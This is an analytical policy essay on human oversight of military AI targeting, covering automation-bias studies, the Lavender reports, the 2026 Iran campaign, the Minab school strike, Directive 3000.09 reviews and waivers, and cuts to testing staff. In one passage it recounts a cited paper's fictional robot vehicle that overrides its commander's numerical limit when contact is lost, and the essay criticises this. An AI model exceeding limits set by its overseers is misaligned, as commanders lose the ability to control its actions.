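Until recently, there was little evidence on whether soldiers can check a machine's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

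Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as an AI algorithm or as a human analyst, and either as extensively tested or as still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it wasn't (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between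 the two.

The study also finds that both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These rates probably overstate their distrust, because they seem to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI. The cadets' figure is 229 rejections in 516 trials, but the AI was right in only about half of those trials, so 229 rejections of correct advice would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations.

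The main result is encouraging, but it comes from volunteers in a classroom. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, scoring 77% during practice while the public scored 52%, little better than chance. They gave an answer before learning the machine's, whereas an analyst working through a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiment also could not measure what happens when software misses something and nobody looks for it. Better software may not help, since earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate.

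People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under stress.

The best-known report of operators who had stopped checking concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected combatants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham published it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the report, Lavender had listed 37,000 people, about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and officers took about 20 seconds to approve each one. If those numbers were right, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and one officer could have approved the whole list in about five 40-hour weeks.

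The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and called the figures "baseless in fact", as The Cove recounts. Kahn and colleagues also think the report of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They think the approvals reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the operators would be less to blame and the commanders more, because the operators would have been applying a threshold their superiors had chosen.

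### The arithmetic of review

The 2026 American campaign against Iran shows roughly how many targets reviewers now face. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, swore in a court declaration that AI had helped US forces send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the document is authentic. On the first day, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That was ten times as many as they could process before they had the Maven Smart System.

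Suppose ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts face 2,000 recommendations. They have 144 seconds for each one if nobody takes a break. A more careful check might take ten minutes, enough to open recent imagery, look for signs of civilians and ask a colleague. At that rate they can check 480 recommendations, and the other 1,520 have to wait or go ahead unchecked.

Suppose that 10% of the recommendations are wrong and that reviewers with 144 seconds for each one catch half of the errors. The list contains 200 errors, and the reviewers miss 100 of them.

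| Time for each recommendation | Number that ten reviewers can check in a shift | Reviewers needed for 2,000 in a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 57,600 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 14,400 | 2 |
| 90 seconds | 3,200 | 7 |
| 144 seconds | 2,000 | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 480 | 42 |

Forty-two trained reviewers is a small number for a force as large as the American military. At the Iran campaign's average pace of 500 targets a day, eleven reviewers could have given every target ten minutes, and twenty-one could have done the same for the first day's thousand. Staff would have considered more targets than they struck, so the number of reviewers needed would be higher, but the military could still supply them. Speed alone therefore doesn't force commanders to skip the checks, and a commander who skips them has chosen to assign people to other work.

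The temptation to cut staff is strong because one of the software's selling points is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Some of those 2,000 were presumably doing work that can be dropped without loss, but others were in a position to notice mistakes.

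Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. A second reviewer who catches half of the 100 errors the first one missed would leave 50. If both rely on the same out-of-date record, the second will miss nearly all 100.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the delay if they notified Congress, and the rule would exempt defensive systems that must respond faster. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that more time helps up to about seven seconds. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

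Noticing a lorry in the next lane is much easier than working out whether a building is still a barracks. At five seconds each, one person could approve all 2,000 recommendations in under three hours. The proposal covers weapons that attack by themselves, and operators usually have longer to review a targeting list, so the comparison is a little unfair. But five seconds looks short even in air defence, which supplies the proposal's main cases. When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the operator had less than ten seconds. ARI itself argues that an operator can't process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less.

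After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Then an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft. The officer either didn't know that the order would have this effect or had forgotten it. Requiring a minimum number of seconds for a decision doesn't help someone who doesn't realise they are making one, and Patriot might well qualify for the exemption anyway.

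ARI accepts that five seconds is a minimum and that operators also need training and a well-designed screen. The proposal's main merit is that it would make human approval the legal default, so anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify the exception.

### What went wrong at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) puts the number at 175 or more, most of them children. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. The school was on the same block as buildings that the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard used, and those buildings were a lawful target.

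The error was years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but nobody had linked the tool to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July 2026 that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strike.

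Much less is known about the part AI played. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but this doesn't show that the school was one of them. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology. They were explaining their own institution's failure, so their account needs outside confirmation. The newspaper itself reports that Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In July, Just Security noted that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error and that the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

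Although the question about AI is unresolved, Minab is strong evidence of the limits of human review. People had looked at the building repeatedly. A reviewer who spent ten minutes with the same database would have found the same wrong label, so extra time would have helped only if the reviewer also checked recent imagery. Operators also could not have connected the analyst's tool to the database. Commanders and the officials above them were responsible for that, and for the decision to keep striking targets whose records were out of date.

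Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, has asked whether calling such a strike a mistake would clear the responsible commanders of criminal liability. That depends largely on what they knew. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and a commander who had heard that the intelligence was years old would struggle to argue that the error was unavoidable. If CNN's sources are right, there were warnings, and the people with authority to act on them went ahead with the strike.

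### Moving the judgment earlier

If operators have too little time and information to catch many errors, human judgment could be exercised through the commander's orders instead, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose in *Meaningful Human Command*. "Meaningful human control" usually means that a person supervises a system directly and can intervene. Hepworth and colleagues object that this gives up the speed of an autonomous machine and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. Under "meaningful human command", the machine acts alone within the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose, method and desired end state. Many Western armies already lead people this way and call it mission command.

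In the paper's fictional example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes. The commander picks one with some tree cover and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news arrives partway through.

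The paper counts this as a success because the vehicle served the intent behind the order. But the vehicle also broke the order's only numerical limit when nobody could object. That is forgivable in an ambulance, but a weapon that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact would be dangerous. Weapons lose contact most often in the jammed conditions that make autonomy attractive. A commander's intent for a weapon therefore needs some absolute limits, such as an area the weapon may never leave, and a default of holding fire when a report gets no answer.

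The paper also concedes that the mutual trust behind mission command doesn't extend to machines, although a commander may gain confidence in one. It proposes securing accountability through the military unit as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with command responsibility, under which a court needs a person to hold responsible.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, would move the judgment earlier, to the design stage. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers whose intelligence links a threat to a white van, so that any white van they meet may carry explosives or a family. Any rule for when to fire trades missed threats against civilian deaths. Santoro thinks armed forces should fix that trade-off in advance, through doctrine and law, because a frightened soldier will make it differently each time. Operators would then monitor the whole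 system rather than approve individual targets, and would step in when they saw signs of failure, such as engagements that drift from the expected pattern.

A common objection is that war is too unpredictable for rules that designers write beforehand. Santoro answers that if a situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive data, one exhausted person with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. That is a fair point when the operator has no information that the system lacks. But sometimes the operator does, since a patrol may have driven past the building that morning and seen children.

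Monitors who watch for patterns can catch only errors that form a pattern. A system that struck Minab based on a seven-year-old image would have looked normal to them, because the target matched the database. To notice a rising error rate, they would need prompt and honest reports of what each strike hit.

Santoro's proposal makes responsibility easier to trace. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed the rules in good faith, and the same would apply to procurement officers and commanders. Military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and intent. But the trade-off itself is a policy choice, like the confidence threshold, and neither an engineer nor a brigade commander has a strong claim to make it alone.

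### Who decides which AI to trust

Soldiers have a stronger claim to judge whether a tool works. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that the meaning of "trustworthy" depends on who defines it. Engineers would define it as technical assurance and might produce systems that are secure but brittle. Lawyers and political appointees would ask for explanations and a human in the loop, which Plummer thinks is mostly so that there is someone to blame. Operators would ask whether a system works in mud and under jamming, lightens their load, and fails gracefully. Plummer, a former Army officer, wants the operators' definition to prevail. Under this proposal, no AI system would enter production without passing an assessment of operator trust, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would settle disputes between the definitions.

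Operators and commanders can judge whether a system works in the field and whether soldiers will use it. Armed forces have bought plenty of equipment that passed laboratory tests and then overheated in the field, and a system that soldiers refuse to use is worthless. Huntington's case for professional autonomy rests on this kind of practical expertise.

But operators would be judging their own tools. Plummer measures their trust by adoption, and people adopt software that saves them work whether or not it is accurate. ARI, where Plummer works, itself warns in its paper on the five-second rule that operators under time pressure trust automation uncritically. Experience in one place may also mislead operators. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. A unit that had used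 it only in the desert could trust it without knowing that it was less accurate in snow.

Operators are therefore well placed to reject a system but not to certify one. Certification requires testers who check the software against known answers and don't depend on it for their next mission. The Pentagon has recently cut the staff who do this testing.

Senior officers disagree about how far to trust these systems. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. An Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado and the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) both contrasted his remarks with the administration's push to expand military AI. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sounded more enthusiastic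 in April, predicting that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part" of American warfare, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026).

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has pressed for speed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports his 9 January order that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order concerned what vendors may forbid and did not change the law of war. Bradley could imagine AI choosing what to hit, provided that people were first confident it would use violence only where they intended. The two men differ mainly over how much proof should come before use. Hegseth is Bradley's superior, but Bradley can speak up and can set stricter rules for his own forces within the orders he receives.

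Hegseth also told a House committee on 29 April that the Pentagon would soon announce "a sub-unified command of autonomous warfare", meaning a joint headquarters beneath one of the combatant commands. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) notes that the budget request for the existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group rose at the same time from about $226 million to about $54 billion. U.S. Southern Command had announced a similarly named body a week earlier, and DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish whether Hegseth meant that one. By October, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the plan was for each of the armed services to set up a component of the new command.

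A specialist command could improve oversight. Its officers would know the weapons better than a brigade staff that first encounters them on deployment, and there would be one identifiable commander to question when something went wrong. But that commander's budget and standing would depend on the success of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop reports that a separate proposal, for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, would include special authority over testing and evaluation and limited authority to buy equipment. If Hegseth's command received similar powers, the same organisation would choose, test and use the weapons and report on the results.

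### Signs of a formality

Retired commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose played down the change. David Deptula, a former Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, said that AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) is different from AI that controls it. Whether AI supports or controls the chain depends on what the person approving the strike does. If the software finds the target, ranks it and proposes the weapon, and a person agrees within seconds, the chain still includes a human decision, but that decision has almost no effect on the outcome.

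Long before modern AI, decades of automation had gradually turned air defence operators into people who approve a machine's choices, according to research by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts cited by ARI. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect the same shift with newer systems. As a system performs well, its users question it less, and they move from making decisions to supervising them without anyone ordering the change. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

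Official instructions offer little guidance on oversight. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security calls for "rigorous oversight" but, as Small Wars Journal points out, doesn't specify who should carry it out or what it should involve. Several Senate bills would require human authority over the use of force, but Just Security finds that they leave open how much time and information a reviewer needs.

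A commander could find out whether staff actually review the recommendations. Supervisors could record how long each review takes and how often reviewers reject a recommendation. They could also add known errors to the list and count how many the staff catch, much as airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If a team approves all the recommendations, including the planted errors, it isn't reviewing them. Stanley's declaration about the Iran campaign gave the numbers of munitions and targets, but neither Task & Purpose nor Just Security reports how many recommendations people rejected.

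## What civilian defence officials can oversee

Senior Pentagon officials can have an unreliable weapon redesigned or cancelled. A commander who receives one usually can't, and can only use it cautiously or not use it. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They have months to decide, but they are judging a type of weapon under expected conditions. Troops will use it later, in places and against targets that the officials don't know about when they approve it.

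### Two approvals

Three people must approve the weapon each time. The U.S. Department of Defense lists what they have to verify at each stage:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
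| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The weapon, its training and its doctrine have been shown to allow it |
| Avoiding harm | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | Someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct it quickly |
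| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

The under secretaries are civilians whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, but the vice chairman is a serving officer. The top level of "civilian" review is therefore a mixed panel, and the officer can block a weapon that both civilians want. This exception to civilian control is sensible because the panel needs someone who knows how troops will use the weapon, and the officer's civilian superiors can still overrule a refusal. But the vice chairman is less independent than the arrangement suggests, because the chairman's organisation also assesses what the armed forces need from such weapons, so the vice chairman may be judging something that colleagues asked for.

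Four kinds of weapon don't need the review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
2. Supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment, such as missiles and drones, rather than at people.
3. Supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same restriction.
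4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by stopping a lorry's engine with microwaves.

An automatic gun that shoots down drones over an airbase while an operator watches is therefore exempt. The Army would need all three approvals to set the same gun to fire by itself at people climbing the fence. Exempt weapons are still subject to the ordinary rules on purchasing, testing and legal review.

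The organisation that builds a weapon makes the first judgment about whether the weapon is exempt. Purchasing rules are supposed to make it record that judgment before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials and officers will advise if the organisation asks, but the Directive doesn't require anyone independent to check the judgment. Commanders of the regional and functional combatant commands must make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon in a way that would have needed approval, which in practice means policing their own units.

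### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Only the three under secretaries and the vice chairman may request a waiver, so an army unit that wants a weapon quickly must persuade one of them to ask. This is a modest safeguard, but these officials are also the reviewers. If two reviewers favour a weapon and the third objects, either supporter could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review.

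The Directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for a waiver or require the review to take place afterwards. Legislation summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver. A waiver lifts the requirement for senior approval and the checklist that goes with it. The Directive's separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that anyone followed them.

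### What the view from the Pentagon adds

Senior officials can compare programmes. Suppose one tank-hunting drone mistakes a lorry for a tank in 2% of its attacks and a rival drone does so in 6%. A commander who has only the worse drone may never learn about the better one. An under secretary can see both sets of results and refuse to field the worse drone. Over 10,000 attacks, that choice would prevent 400 mistakes, far more than any operator could prevent by watching a screen.

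Civilian officials can also demand evidence that a system works. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the standards for tests during development. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the plans for testing major weapons in realistic conditions. If a system has been shown to work only in the desert, these officials can insist on trials in snow, which a deployed commander has neither the test range nor the time to run.

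None of this lets officials see a particular engagement. No review of a drone's design could reveal that children are using a building on a particular morning. At most, officials can set conditions in advance that make mistaken strikes less likely. They might require targeting software to show the date when someone last checked each building, or to reject targets whose records are more than a year old. Either rule could have helped at Minab, where the record was out of date. But the Directive doesn't require a senior review of targeting software that isn't a weapon.

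*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes changing that by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the largest gap in the review, but it would also give the officials far more work, because such software changes much more often than a missile does. The Directive requires a new review when changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it "outside the scope of what was previously approved", and somebody would have to decide whether each update did that.

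The review is hard to evaluate because there may have been so few. Before the 2023 revision, when the Directive was about ten years old, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had tried to build a weapon that needed the review. Developers may also have designed their weapons to avoid it, which could be good if it kept operators in charge of selecting targets, but bad if developers only described the weapons differently.

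Since the revision, the public has learned little more. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". The Pentagon can easily justify keeping a weapon's capabilities secret, but a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal very little to an enemy. Without that count, voters can't tell whether these officials have ever refused to approve a weapon.

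### Accountability in the chain of command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster, limits vendors' power over the systems they sell, and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as placing accountability inside the military hierarchy rather than with external regulators.

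The clause is narrower than that summary. It makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met, and the obligations just listed concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. They do not cover a wrongly chosen target in Iran, for which commanders answer under the law of war, as they did before the memorandum.

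NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". A chain of command helps settle disagreements within it, because a superior can overrule a subordinate. In the United States, operational orders run from the president to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commanders. But the under secretaries and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who approve autonomous weapons are not in that chain. If they approve a weapon on weak evidence and it later kills the wrong people, an inquiry that follows the chain of command will reach the operator, the commander and the defence secretary, but not the officials who approved the weapon.

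The Pentagon has described responsibility in much the same way. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed official as saying that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The official is right that software should not be blamed. But the official also said that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is hard to reconcile with the Directive's process for approving autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit these weapons.

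### The update that has not appeared

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. In early December there was still no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which could contain relevant rules. For now, outsiders can check decisions only against the 2023 text.

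The memorandum gave little indication of what should change. It called for the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, which could justify either stricter review or quicker approval. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

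Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, raised the opposite problem, that a policy on AI may be out of date within six months. An annual review would help with that, but it would also give the department a regular opportunity to relax the directive, which it can already rewrite whenever it likes.

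### The staff behind the signatures

An under secretary relies on staff to run trials and read test logs, so the approval is about as reliable as their work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the office that oversees realistic testing. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, removed all but one of its senior executives, and ended contractor support within seven days. The office sent out six rounds of redundancy notices between June and October, before a government-wide pause in November. Staffing has since partly recovered.

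The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, examined the results. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. That is fewer than two programmes per post with 126 posts, and nearly six with 30. The comparison is rough because the posts include administrators and leave out military staff. But the people who monitor individual programmes also told auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They thought troops had become more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

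The office's staff also lost some of the secure rooms where they could read classified material, and a halt in a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The auditors recorded improvements, including streamlined processes and a new technical director, but concluded that the cuts limited how many programmes the office could oversee and how closely.

The GAO's findings cover weapons in general, and they don't show that a faulty autonomous weapon has reached the troops. But autonomous weapons depend on this kind of testing more than most, because software that recognises targets may do well in one setting and badly in another, while a rifle behaves much the same way in every trial. Someone has to think of the settings where the software might fail and arrange trials there. If the testing office lacks the resources to do so, the under secretaries will rely mainly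 on evidence from the organisation that wants the weapon approved.

In 2022 the Pentagon chose a smaller office to oversee the responsible use of AI. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to GAO findings described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The review's three approvers must check that a weapon's AI fits the department's ethical principles and its plan for putting them into practice. They can still sign, but they have very little specialist help in judging whether the AI meets those requirements.

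### Why the Pentagon wants less review

Hegseth expected the DOT&E cuts to save $300 million a year and to improve "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". His order was to remove work that was redundant or that the law didn't require, and some of it may have been both. But Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* describes a separate GAO report on the department's wider civilian job cuts. The GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan for reviewing the effects of those cuts, although the law requires an analysis before such reductions. The expected DOT&E savings are less than 1% of the roughly $54 billion that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group.

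On 9 January, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in which Hegseth describes military AI as a race where "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy requires them to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and calls for vendors' newest models to be available to the military within 30 days of public release.

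Hegseth made a more specific case in June, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), writing that adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States has been slow to field its own. Delay can kill people, because a base without a working defence against drones is in danger every day that an application awaits approval. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes slow approvals of radio frequencies and laborious safety reviews as long-standing obstacles.

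This is a good argument for faster reviews, but faster reviews of the same quality would usually need more reviewers. With fewer reviewers, either the queue grows or each review gets shorter. Delays over radio frequencies are also a poor reason to cut the staff who check whether a weapon hits the right target.

The new rules for counter-drone equipment give reviewers a reason to avoid refusing requests. A September memorandum told them to treat delay as an operational risk. Under a revised version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A refusal will therefore be reported at once, while a reviewer who approves a bad system may hear nothing until it fails, perhaps years later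 and under someone else. By Feaver's arithmetic, reviewers who expect trouble only when they refuse will refuse less often.

### Overseers who also have to deliver

The June memorandum created a single manager for most unmanned systems, excluding current major programmes. The manager directs development and purchasing, sets safety standards, oversees operational testing, and decides when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. This is a strong power, and having one responsible person should make it easier to establish who made a decision. But the manager's task is to field unmanned systems quickly, and halting one would work against that. The memorandum also exempts the manager's staff, who work to speed up fielding, from hiring freezes and job cuts, a protection that the independent testers lacked.

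The arrangement also weakens the Directive's approvers. The acquisition under secretary must now support the manager on purchasing matters, but must also decide whether the manager's autonomous weapons are fit to field. The acquisition and research under secretaries and the vice chairman sit on a board that directs the manager, chaired by the Deputy Secretary, who can waive the review. The policy under secretary is the only one of the four approvers without a guaranteed seat, and must coordinate any policy on unmanned systems with the manager.

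The research under secretary has a second conflicting job. The January strategy directed the under secretary to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, but the board may not be able to waive it, because the strategy doesn't mention the Directive and the Directive reserves waivers to the Deputy Secretary. If the board can waive it, an official who must approve weapons could help remove the approval requirement.

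Some authority may soon pass from civilians to an officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command, under a four-star commander, to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Officials were due to talk to Congress by the end of December about purchasing powers for the command. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Directive's three approvals would still apply, but the under secretaries would be reviewing weapons sponsored by a powerful commander who had bought them and planned to use them.

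### Signs that the review is failing

Waivers are the easiest thing to count. One waiver during a war is little evidence of a problem, but if the Deputy Secretary waives the review more often than the three approvers complete it, waivers have become the normal procedure. Repeated waivers for the same weapon would also be a bad sign, because officials who have had two years to review it can hardly call the need urgent.

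Avoiding review is harder to detect because it leaves fewer records. A weapon's category can depend on how its operator uses it, as with the Altius drone that Just Security describes. A developer could call such a drone semi-autonomous, skip the review, and leave an autonomous mode in the software. The Directive forbids this, since it exempts only weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously, but someone would have to check for such a mode. An inspector could take ten exempt weapons and compare the recorded reasons for their exemptions with how units use the weapons.

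The armed services could also try to avoid the fielding review by calling a deployment an experiment. The Directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, while Hegseth's strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation" with AI in operators' hands. The exclusion properly covers a trial on a training range. But if troops take the weapon into combat, they are using it operationally and the fielding review applies, whatever the paperwork calls it. DOT&E staff told the GAO that the services could also avoid some realistic trials by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. The Directive requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons whichever route a programme takes, but officials need enough staff to enforce this.

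Vacant posts are the earliest warning, since they appear before any weapon fails. Some vacancies have ordinary causes. Hegseth froze civilian hiring in February 2025, which may explain part of the shortage in the responsible-AI office. But he could approve exceptions, and a year later seven of the office's ten posts were still empty.

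## What legislatures and their auditors can oversee

A legislature can impose duties concerning military AI that no defence secretary may cancel, but it relies on the secretary's staff to carry them out. Hegseth, for example, could cut most of the posts in the Pentagon's testing office but couldn't close it, because Congress had created it by law. Lawmakers can shape most of the decisions made before a strike and find out afterwards what happened, but they will never approve a target or stop a strike in progress.

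### Six powers

Congress has six main ways to intervene, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Power | Decisions it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a use | Requirements, development, fielding and rules for use, and through them operations and targets | Both chambers and usually the president must agree |
| Write a standard into law | The same, plus testing, stopping an engagement and investigating harm | The Pentagon interprets the standard |
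| Withhold money | Development, testing, fielding, operations, withdrawal | Hard to aim at one piece of software |
| Require notice | Approval of development and fielding, changes to rules, investigations | Congress learns of the decision but can't refuse it |
| Hold hearings | Any decision, usually afterwards | Witnesses can evade questions |
| Order audits | Requirements, testing, fielding, investigations, funding | Auditors recommend but can't compel |

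Congress's strongest powers are the hardest to use. A ban needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A hearing needs only one committee, and a single senator can write a letter demanding a briefing. Congress also cannot reserve the right to approve each weapon itself, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overrule an executive decision. Congress would have to pass a new law to block even one drone.

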